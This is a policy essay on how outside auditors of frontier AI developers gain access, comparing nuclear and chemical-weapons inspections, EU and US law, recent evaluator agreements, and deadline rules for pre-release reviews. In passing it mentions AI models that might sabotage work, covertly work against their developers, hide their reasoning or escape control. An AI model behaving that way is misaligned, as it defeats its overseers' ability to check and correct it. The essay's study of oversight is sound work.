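Some of these fears have a legal basis. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy law, trade-secret protection and export controls, which can bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They also note that when several companies share an auditor, one company's secrets may reach another. With so few auditors, sharing will be hard to avoid. Developers may also fear embarrassment. That is no reason to withhold anything, but the same document can contain both a trade secret and an embarrassing fact. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants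 Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, this overlap has already caused disputes, because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks.

Many data centres belong to cloud companies that are not being audited, and these companies would also have to agree to a visit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a check in which the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each one is in use. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors can later visit to compare the usage reports with the hardware and look for tampering.

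### The clauses of an access agreement

The scope clause sets out which systems, records and people the auditor may have access to. It can either list what the auditor may see or allow access to everything except listed exclusions. The second is much better for the auditor, who can't ask for a log without knowing it exists. Either way, the clause should let the auditor widen the inquiry when something unexpected turns up. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to specify when access may expand, shrink or end, so that a developer can't make up a new restriction partway through an audit.

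A notice clause fixes how long the developer has to prepare. Long notice gives a company time to tidy its files, while very short notice may mean that key engineers are unavailable. The period can vary with the request. A week is reasonable for a round of interviews and a day for existing records. An auditor with a standing connection to the logs doesn't need to give notice. The developer also needs a deadline for answering follow-up questions, or it can slow the audit down without refusing anything.

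Brundage and colleagues base their idea of secure rooms for audits on company mergers, in which the buyer's advisers study the seller's secrets in an isolated "clean room". These advisers, called a "clean team", stay out of any business decision where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI auditor could similarly work at the developer's offices or on a monitored company laptop. The room should also protect the auditor, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Secure computation can help prevent this. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

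Confidentiality clauses bind people who have had access to a developer's information, usually through nondisclosure agreements, liability for leaks and professional sanctions. An evaluator also needs internal rules, particularly if it works for competing developers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. A mandatory scheme needs one exception to these restrictions so that the auditor is free to tell the regulator about a violation. Otherwise, a nondisclosure agreement could defeat the purpose of the audit.

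A developer can have one of three levels of control over what the auditor publishes. If the developer must approve the report, it can suppress an unfavorable one. If it may only redact, it can hide evidence, but the conclusion is still published. If it only receives a draft in advance, it can point out errors but can't remove anything. A clause that permits redactions should also allow the auditor to disclose that the developer made them and whether they affected the conclusions. Otherwise, when a report contains little evidence, readers can't tell whether the auditor had little or the developer redacted it.

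Most drafting effort probably goes into the clauses above, but their effect depends on the disputes clause. Brundage and colleagues propose rapid escalation and independent mediation, so that an argument about one request does not hold up the audit. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, because they could not get the evidence. The refusal then appears in the published result, and the developer has to weigh that against keeping the information private.

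### Nuclear safeguards

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make weapons. They settle the terms of access in layers, following a model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153.

The general agreement comes first. Under Article III of the treaty, a country that joins now must begin negotiating by the day it deposits its ratification, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The two sides have fairly little to negotiate because the text follows the model. Many countries still missed the deadline, and the IAEA had no rights under the general agreement until they signed it.

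Next, the country sends the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.

The two sides then write "subsidiary arrangements", which set out how the general procedures will be applied. They must make every effort to bring these into force within 90 days of the general agreement, and can set a later date only if both agree. In practice, the arrangements have a general part and an attachment for each facility. Each attachment lists the "strategic points" where inspectors may take measurements or install seals and cameras.

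The IAEA may apply its procedures to the material in a country's inventory from the day the general agreement takes effect, even if the subsidiary arrangements and attachments are unfinished. Inspectors can make ad hoc visits, with at least a week's notice, to any location where the initial report or an inspection connected with it indicates nuclear material. Once the strategic points are fixed, routine inspections normally cover only those points and the relevant records. Routine inspections require 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive facilities and a week's notice elsewhere.

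This arrangement gives both sides a reason to finish the attachment. A plant operator who wants to keep inspectors out of the rest of the building needs the attachment because it specifies where they may go. The IAEA wants it because it allows inspections at shorter notice and permanent equipment. If inspectors had to stay outside until the attachment was ready, the operator would benefit from delaying it.

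The model agreement also lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, provided that inspectors can examine it there and return to it later. This rule would suit AI developers, since an auditor could read a training recipe under the same terms. The right to return matters because an auditor who could not take a copy may need to check a finding months afterwards.

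Disputes can go to arbitration, but if the IAEA's board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the country to act without delay, even while the dispute continues.

A serious weakness of the scheme was its dependence on what countries declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside facilities that the IAEA was inspecting, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. A developer's equivalent of the initial report would be a list of its models, and an auditor could miss any that the developer left off.

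### Chemical weapons and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses facility agreements for individual sites. For weapons stores and the few facilities allowed to make the most dangerous chemicals, the agreement is generally due within 180 days after the Convention takes effect for the country or after the facility is first declared. Inspectors first visit promptly after the declaration, partly to work on the agreement.

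The sequence is even clearer for commercial plants that handle "Schedule 2" chemicals, which could contribute to weapons but also have legitimate uses. After the initial inspection, the country and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have 90 days to conclude a facility agreement, unless they agree that they don't need one. They therefore negotiate about a plant that the inspectors have already seen. AI auditors currently have to propose a scope before they know how a company organises its records, so a short first visit would help them too.

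The Convention also allows "challenge inspections", which one member can request at any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours. The inspected country can't refuse. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and must let the team inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival at the border.

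The two sides use those four and a half days to negotiate the boundary of the site and how much the inspectors will see. Meanwhile, the country must record the vehicles leaving the site, and once the inspectors arrive they can watch the exits and take air or soil samples around the edge. These measures make it harder to remove evidence during the negotiations.

Inside the perimeter, the country may use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit laboratory tests to checking whether particular banned chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the country gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

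A developer might refuse to show an auditor the code it used to train a model because the code reveals a valuable method. If the auditor wants to know whether training rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, the auditor could write a search, and the developer could run it on the files under supervision and hand over only the matching passages. If the result is ambiguous, the developer has to offer another way to address the concern.

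Managed access is harder to apply to software than to chemicals. Inspectors can still look for a banned substance after a country switches off a factory's computers, but an AI developer's computers hold most of the evidence. It is also unclear how well challenge inspections work under pressure, because no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

### What may an examiner do before the agreement is signed?

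A statute's answer to this question largely determines who has the stronger hand in the negotiations.

| Scheme | Time limit for settling the details | What examiners may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Every effort to finish within 90 days of the general agreement | Visit the locations of declared material with a week's notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 plants | 90 days after the initial inspection | They have already carried out the initial inspection |
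| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Access no later than 108 hours after arrival | Watch the exits and take samples around the perimeter |
| Voluntary AI evaluations | None | Only what the developer chooses to allow |

A legislature could give AI auditors a similar starting position by publishing a model agreement that applies automatically until the parties sign their own. From the first day, an auditor might be entitled to read the safety framework and test records on site, interview the executive responsible for them, and query every model in use through an interface. The developer would have to preserve its logs. Access to more sensitive material, such as weights and training code, could begin when the parties sign their own agreement or on a fixed date, whichever came first.

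If the temporary terms are very generous to the auditor, a developer may face real security risks before anyone has built a secure room, but if they allow too little access, the developer will be happy to keep them indefinitely. One option, based on the nuclear model, is to make temporary access broad but cumbersome, so that both sides would prefer something better.

The FRONTIER Act's right of access to whatever is "reasonably necessary" would be a good general rule, but it could lead to a dispute over each item an auditor requests. A private auditor is in a weak position to win those disputes because the developer is also its client, whereas the IAEA does not depend on repeat business from the countries it inspects.

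### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an access agreement. It can do so when the documents it obtained from the provider are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level. It must first consult the board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

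The process can begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the AI Office asks how the provider tests the model and guards against systemic risk. The Commission may then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In its request, it must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusal. The provider must comply, and can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it fails to give access.

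A developer can still argue during the dialogue, but the Commission sets the deadline, so stalling has consequences. This puts the Commission in a stronger position than any private evaluator.

Article 92 gives officials much better access to the model than to the company. It does not empower them to enter offices or data centres or to interview staff. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission can enter business premises, copy records and ask employees for explanations on the spot. An evaluation under Article 92 could show that a model is dangerous without revealing that a manager overruled the safety team.

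The practical terms, such as where an outside expert reads a provider's source code and on whose computer, depend on implementing rules that Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt. These rules must cover the detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations and the selection of outside experts.

### What outside evaluators have received

Access has deepened since 2025, mostly at Anthropic. In a 2025 pilot, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. For its review of a February 2026 report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. When Anthropic planned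 changes in response, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

These mainly examined the company's written argument. The four-company pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further and let METR read the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit evaluations for approval.

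But each company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, the public might never have known. METR also disclosed that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It attributed some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. A legal right of access would reduce that need.

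Evaluators can do some work without a developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on what particular models can do. METR produced three of them, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, without the developers' involvement. It worked in partnership with the developers of the American models on the list.

Government evaluators have their own access arrangements. Anthropic has described ongoing testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and says that governments contribute expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. These evaluators can offer a company expertise that a private auditor can't, which may make it easier for them to get access.

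The hardest test of publication rights came in November 2026. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's own help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

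Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the redacted pages. A regulator who could read them could say whether the company had removed too much, without making the sensitive details public.

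The terms did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic. On the same day, METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer with a veto might well have kept the second finding private.

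### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic acknowledged there were still no agreed standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. Reuters reported that month that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

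Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and on October 15 it announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It has created three tiers of access. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The middle tier provides more information and lets the evaluator publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier while it reviews one chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards.

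This is a kind of staging based on trust, and a sensible way to start with an unfamiliar evaluator. In a mandatory scheme, though, the regulator should decide which evaluators move up a tier, because a company that makes this decision can keep a demanding evaluator in the tier where evaluators need permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. thezvi quotes many of the terms. The published terms for Apollo are detailed enough to compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

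| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company hardware, office space, and internal systems roughly as the company's own risk staff see them | In the first stage, selected models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developer |
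| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Right to complain | METR can publicly question redactions without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how redactions or a refusal to confirm affect its conclusions |

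The first column starts with full access and lists exceptions, while the second lists what is available. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news article, reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. If the matter is important enough, Anthropic generally tries to share architecture after an internal review. An internal barrier also keeps the METR team's findings from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

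Architecture is a large exclusion because it may affect how easily anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. Anthropic's exception for important cases resembles managed access, but Anthropic decides which cases are important and doesn't have to provide an answer another way if it refuses.

Under OpenAI's rule on conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes. But auditors interview people partly to learn things that the records omit, and those are the statements Apollo will find hardest to prove. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

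The other OpenAI engagements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second engagement, planned for early 2027, would give Transluce more access, including to information on how test results affect release decisions.

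thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to some of the staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support them on this point. A six-week study of selected tests is useful research, and few employees would recognise it as their own level of access.

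Both companies could change these terms when the contracts end, or sooner if the contracts allow it. A statute could make the better terms permanent.

### The American limit on inspections without a warrant

An American law that lets government inspectors enter a laboratory must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it included a procedure for obtaining a warrant if a plant's owner refused to admit inspectors for a routine visit.

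The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's*, from 1978. A federal workplace-safety inspector had asked to see the non-public areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The law allowed such inspections without a warrant, but the owner refused, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. An agency can get a warrant without evidence that the particular business has broken the law, however, if it chose that business under a general, neutral plan. A published schedule that sends inspectors to every covered developer once a year would probably count as such a plan.

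The warrant requirement has an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must substitute for a warrant by giving owners clear notice and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

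Lawmakers might hope that courts will treat frontier AI as a closely regulated industry, but *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes that risky to rely on. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they were punished. The Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

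Frontier developers have no long history of licensing and inspection, which counts against applying the exception to them. The government's best reply is that the Court considered hotels inherently harmless, and the people drafting these laws don't see frontier AI that way. A court might accept that argument after several years of detailed regulation, but a statute that relies on it from the start could lose its inspection power in the first lawsuit.

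A safer statute would have officials ask for consent first. If the developer refused, they could subpoena records or seek a warrant for premises under the yearly schedule. The developer could challenge a subpoena before a judge or other neutral official within a few days, and would face no penalty until that person ruled. Courts already allow officials to act without a warrant in a true emergency.

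The developer would also have to preserve its records while a challenge was pending. *Patel* supports such temporary measures, since the Court said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may guard a hotel's register until the hearing. This resembles watching the exits of a chemical plant during negotiations. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to stop deleting logs automatically, perhaps with a third party holding a sealed copy.

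Private auditors are in a different position because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it. An auditor whom an Illinois developer chooses and pays will normally enter by consent, under a contract. An examiner whom the state assigns, and who reports to the state, looks more like a government agent. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways conducted under federal rules as government searches. If California's legislators place verification organizations inside laboratories, they should give those organizations the same subpoena and warrant procedures as state inspectors, in case a developer refuses entry.

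## What should happen if an approval deadline passes without a decision?

Neither the Illinois audit nor the examinations in the FRONTIER Act can delay a model's release, so if the examiner is slow, only the report is late.

A review required before release is different because the finished model has to wait for the reviewer. Some of these reviews end in a report, and the company may release the model regardless of the findings. In others, the reviewer approves or refuses the release. Both kinds need a deadline, or an official could block a model forever by never finishing the review. The law then needs a default rule for what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline.

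### Release or hold

If the default is release, the developer may launch its model once the deadline passes. The public then bears the risk of the delay, because people are exposed to a model that nobody outside the company has finished examining. The developer gains from a slow review, so it has little reason to answer the reviewer's questions quickly. The legislature also feels little pressure to pay for more reviewers, since no product is visibly held up.

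If the model stays on hold after the deadline, the developer loses revenue and its customers go without the model, including any who would have used it to fix security flaws. The reviewer also has less reason to hurry, because officials get blamed for approving a disaster but rarely for delaying benefits. However, developers will want the reviewer to have enough staff and may pay for them, as American drug companies did when they accepted user fees in 1992 in return for faster reviews.

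American drug law has used both defaults. Under the 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. In September 1960 an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, went to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She thought the safety evidence was poor and kept ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company gave up in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the default that year, and since then a new drug has needed the FDA's approval.

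Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market despite the default rule, but a busier reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. The FDA still uses default release for clinical trials, which a company may generally start 30 days after applying unless the agency objects. That is easier to defend because a trial exposes a limited number of volunteers and the FDA can stop it.

For AI, the case for default hold is much stronger for a release of weights than for a small update to a hosted model, because anyone can keep a copy of published weights. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, though it can't undo harm already done.

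### OpenAI's proposal

One of the most prominent proposals for default release comes from OpenAI, a company it would regulate. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal framework, on June 2, 2026. Sixteen days later, the Institute for Security and Technology issued a copy under the same title, annotated with criticism by Fatima Faisal Khan, so readers could easily mistake the proposal for the institute's own.

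Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before public release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could deploy "without penalty". OpenAI does not propose a length for the deadline.

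Even a damning evaluation could not stop a launch, so a missed deadline mainly deprives the public of information. Customers would not learn what CAISI would have found, and the developer would have no findings to respond to. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* noted that it is also unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy.

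Khan mainly objects that the rule is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. She expects CAISI to be short of expert staff and classified computing facilities, even with the roughly $100 million a year that she reads in an early House draft. Disclosure and later liability may be enough for most of the framework, but liability does not undo a catastrophe. She would match the funding to the workload or replace the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also grants that OpenAI has a legitimate reason for its design, to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its product.

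OpenAI does not appear to have answered her. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* restates that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. The blueprint contains a partial answer, because the evaluations would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That would prevent many early failures, but it would not help if companies later submitted more models than CAISI had planned for.

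Anthropic published a very different plan eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, the plan is modeled on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. Neither company is a neutral judge of how much delay the public should accept.

### A queue of forty models a year

Suppose five companies each submit eight models a year, and each review takes one team 30 days. The 40 reviews would take 1,200 team-days. Three teams working every day of the year would supply only 1,095, so they would fall behind by three and a half reviews a year. Four teams would supply 1,460 and be busy 82 percent of the time.

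Four teams sound like enough, but they are not if models arrive at irregular times. When all four are busy, the next model has to wait, and if the law allows exactly 30 days for a 30-day review, any wait at all means a missed deadline. Telephone engineers solved the same problem a century ago to work out how many callers would find every line busy. If *a* is the average workload (1,200 ÷ 365, or about 3.29 teams) and *n* is the number of teams, the share of models that find no free team is:

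(aⁿ/n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

This formula assumes that models arrive at random and that a team does not start a review it cannot finish in time. The waits in the last column are approximate and assume that models are reviewed in the order they arrive.

| Teams | Share of time needed to review everything | Models released unreviewed each year (default release) | Average wait before a review starts (default hold) |
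|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110% | 15 | Grows by about 35 days every year |
| 4 | 82% | 9 or 10 | 2 weeks |
| 5 | 66% | 5 | 3 days |
| 8 | 41% | About one every two years | Less than a day |

With four teams, nearly a quarter of the models would go out unreviewed under default release. Under default hold, the same four teams would review every model, but with an average delay of two weeks on top of the review itself. A legislature that wants default release and few missed reviews would have to pay for eight teams that are idle more than half the time. This spare capacity makes the deadline workable, though budget officials tend to see idle staff as waste.

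If the law allowed one 30-day extension, four teams would miss the deadline for perhaps one or two models a year instead of nine or ten, because few models would have to wait more than 30 days for a free team.

Real releases may cluster more than random ones, because rivals have reason to launch at about the same time. If all five companies submitted in one week, the fifth would wait nearly a month for a team. Under default release, a company could also deliberately submit in a busy week. The reviewer could prevent this by requiring a few weeks' notice and assigning starting dates. Eight submissions a year is an assumption, and more frequent releases would require more teams.

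### What the US government reviews now

Officially, American developers do not need government approval to release a model. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to take part, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

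President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a voluntary review focused on hacking. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

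Trump's final executive order on AI does not say what happens if the agencies need more than 30 days for their review. Since the review is voluntary, the developer can presumably go ahead. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that one draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some companies preferred about 14. Trump postponed the signing in May, saying that the order could have been "a blocker".

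But within two weeks the government had used a much stronger power. The Associated Press story *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, only days after unveiling them. The Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) identifies the directive as a Commerce Department export control.

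On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials were to approve each customer individually. OpenAI went along with this, but O'Brien reports that it objected to making such a process "the long-term default".

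In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to a repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The official also said that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the same story.

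In August the administration finished its detailed framework for the voluntary reviews but did not make it public. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to 高, officials went over it with more than ten companies at a closed meeting on August 4, and it covers only closed models, not those with downloadable weights. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House still had not published the framework.

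This record supports only part of ARI's August statement that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The criteria are unspecified as far as the public can tell, but "regularly preventing" is too strong for the two publicly known cases. In one, the government forced a company to withdraw models it had already released, and in the other it narrowed a launch and delayed wider access. Companies may have held back other models without saying so, but ARI gives no examples.

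Despite the official denial, companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, according to Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The voluntary review ends after 30 days at most, but news reports mention no deadline for the Commerce directive, and Reporter.gr says that Anthropic needed weeks of negotiation to restore access. In practice, the directive was a default hold with no end date. A statute that let officials block models but held them to a deadline and published criteria could leave developers better protected than they were in June.

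### Extensions, limited releases and conditions

A legislature could allow one extension, as Khan suggests, rather than choose between full release and no release. American merger review works roughly like this. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may complete the deal if officials do nothing. Officials can extend the wait once by demanding more information, and a final 30-day wait generally starts only when the companies have substantially supplied it.

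The last feature would suit AI reviews because a developer could not use up the review period by sending its test records late. The reviewer should have to list the missing items at the start of the extension. Otherwise, it could keep restarting the review period, as Kelsey did. Her judgment about thalidomide was right, but a hostile official could use the same tactic to delay a safe model for years. An extension only postpones the deadline, so the law still needs to say what happens if the extension ends without a decision.

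A limited release could be that rule. When the extension runs out, the developer could offer the model to a restricted group, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in June, while the reviewer finishes. This reduces the harm from delay because some customers get the model and the developer earns some revenue. It works best against misuse, since a vetted customer such as a hospital network is unlikely to plan a cyberattack. It offers much less protection against a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen with few users or none.

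Someone also has to choose the first customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in this choice against companies in conflict with the administration. At the time, Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Fixed eligibility rules would reduce this danger. For example, a law could make all operators of critical infrastructure that meet a published security standard eligible, and let the developer choose among them.

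The developer could also release the model to everyone under temporary conditions. It might have to keep certain safeguards switched on, watch for specific kinds of misuse, report problems within a day and withhold the weights. The FDA does something similar when it approves a drug for a serious illness on early evidence and requires the manufacturer to complete further trials. Some manufacturers have taken years longer than planned to complete them. The conditions on an AI developer would therefore need end dates, and permission to offer the model should lapse if the developer breaks the conditions.

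These rules can be applied in sequence. For a new hosted model, the reviewer might get 30 days and one 30-day extension. If the reviewer still had not decided, the developer could make a limited release under conditions. A minor update to a model that the reviewer had already examined could go out after the first 30 days. The release of model weights would have to wait for the reviewer's decision, but the developer could ask a court to order one. This is more complicated than a single default, but each step puts the burden of delay where it is easier to bear or reverse.

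### Emergency orders that expire

An emergency order, by contrast, is meant to stop a model that may already be in use. In ARI's blueprint, senior officials named in statute could temporarily halt the development, internal use or release of a model that threatened severe harm. They could also order particular safeguards or recall a model already in service. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

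Once the government has asked the court to uphold the order, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on an expedited schedule. It also lapses if the court does not rule within a fixed period, whose length ARI does not specify. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer could appeal.

If either deadline is missed, the default is release. This makes sense because the government has acted before anyone independent has looked at its evidence. If officials issued an order on Friday evening, they would have until Monday evening to file, which is tight but possible if they had prepared the evidence first. The developer could lose three days of business to a weak order that the government then dropped. The blueprint does not say whether officials could issue a second order on the same facts. They should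 not be able to, because otherwise the 72-hour limit would barely constrain them.

The second deadline is riskier. A judge who has never handled a case about AI might need weeks to understand classified test results, and a dangerous model would return to service if the period ran out first. The statute could let the court extend the order once for a stated reason, and could provide technical advisers in advance.

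ARI chooses the other default for ordinary disputes about safeguards, where work stops until the two sides agree. The blueprint mentions no time limit, so a developer might wait longer over a disputed safeguard than over an alleged emergency. Adding the same 72-hour limit, or a somewhat longer one, would help. California's proposed shutdown power will need similar rules if legislators adopt it.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

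A default hold protects the public from a reviewer who does nothing, but not from one who decides too quickly. The best evidence on this comes from the FDA. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the FDA agrees to target times for its decisions. It now aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock starts after a 60-day initial check, so the totals are about twelve and eight months.

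If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market. The agency can also meet the target by sending a letter that explains why it won't approve the drug yet, and it can add three months if the company submits major new material. But Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, so the FDA would risk losing money and political support if it often missed its targets.

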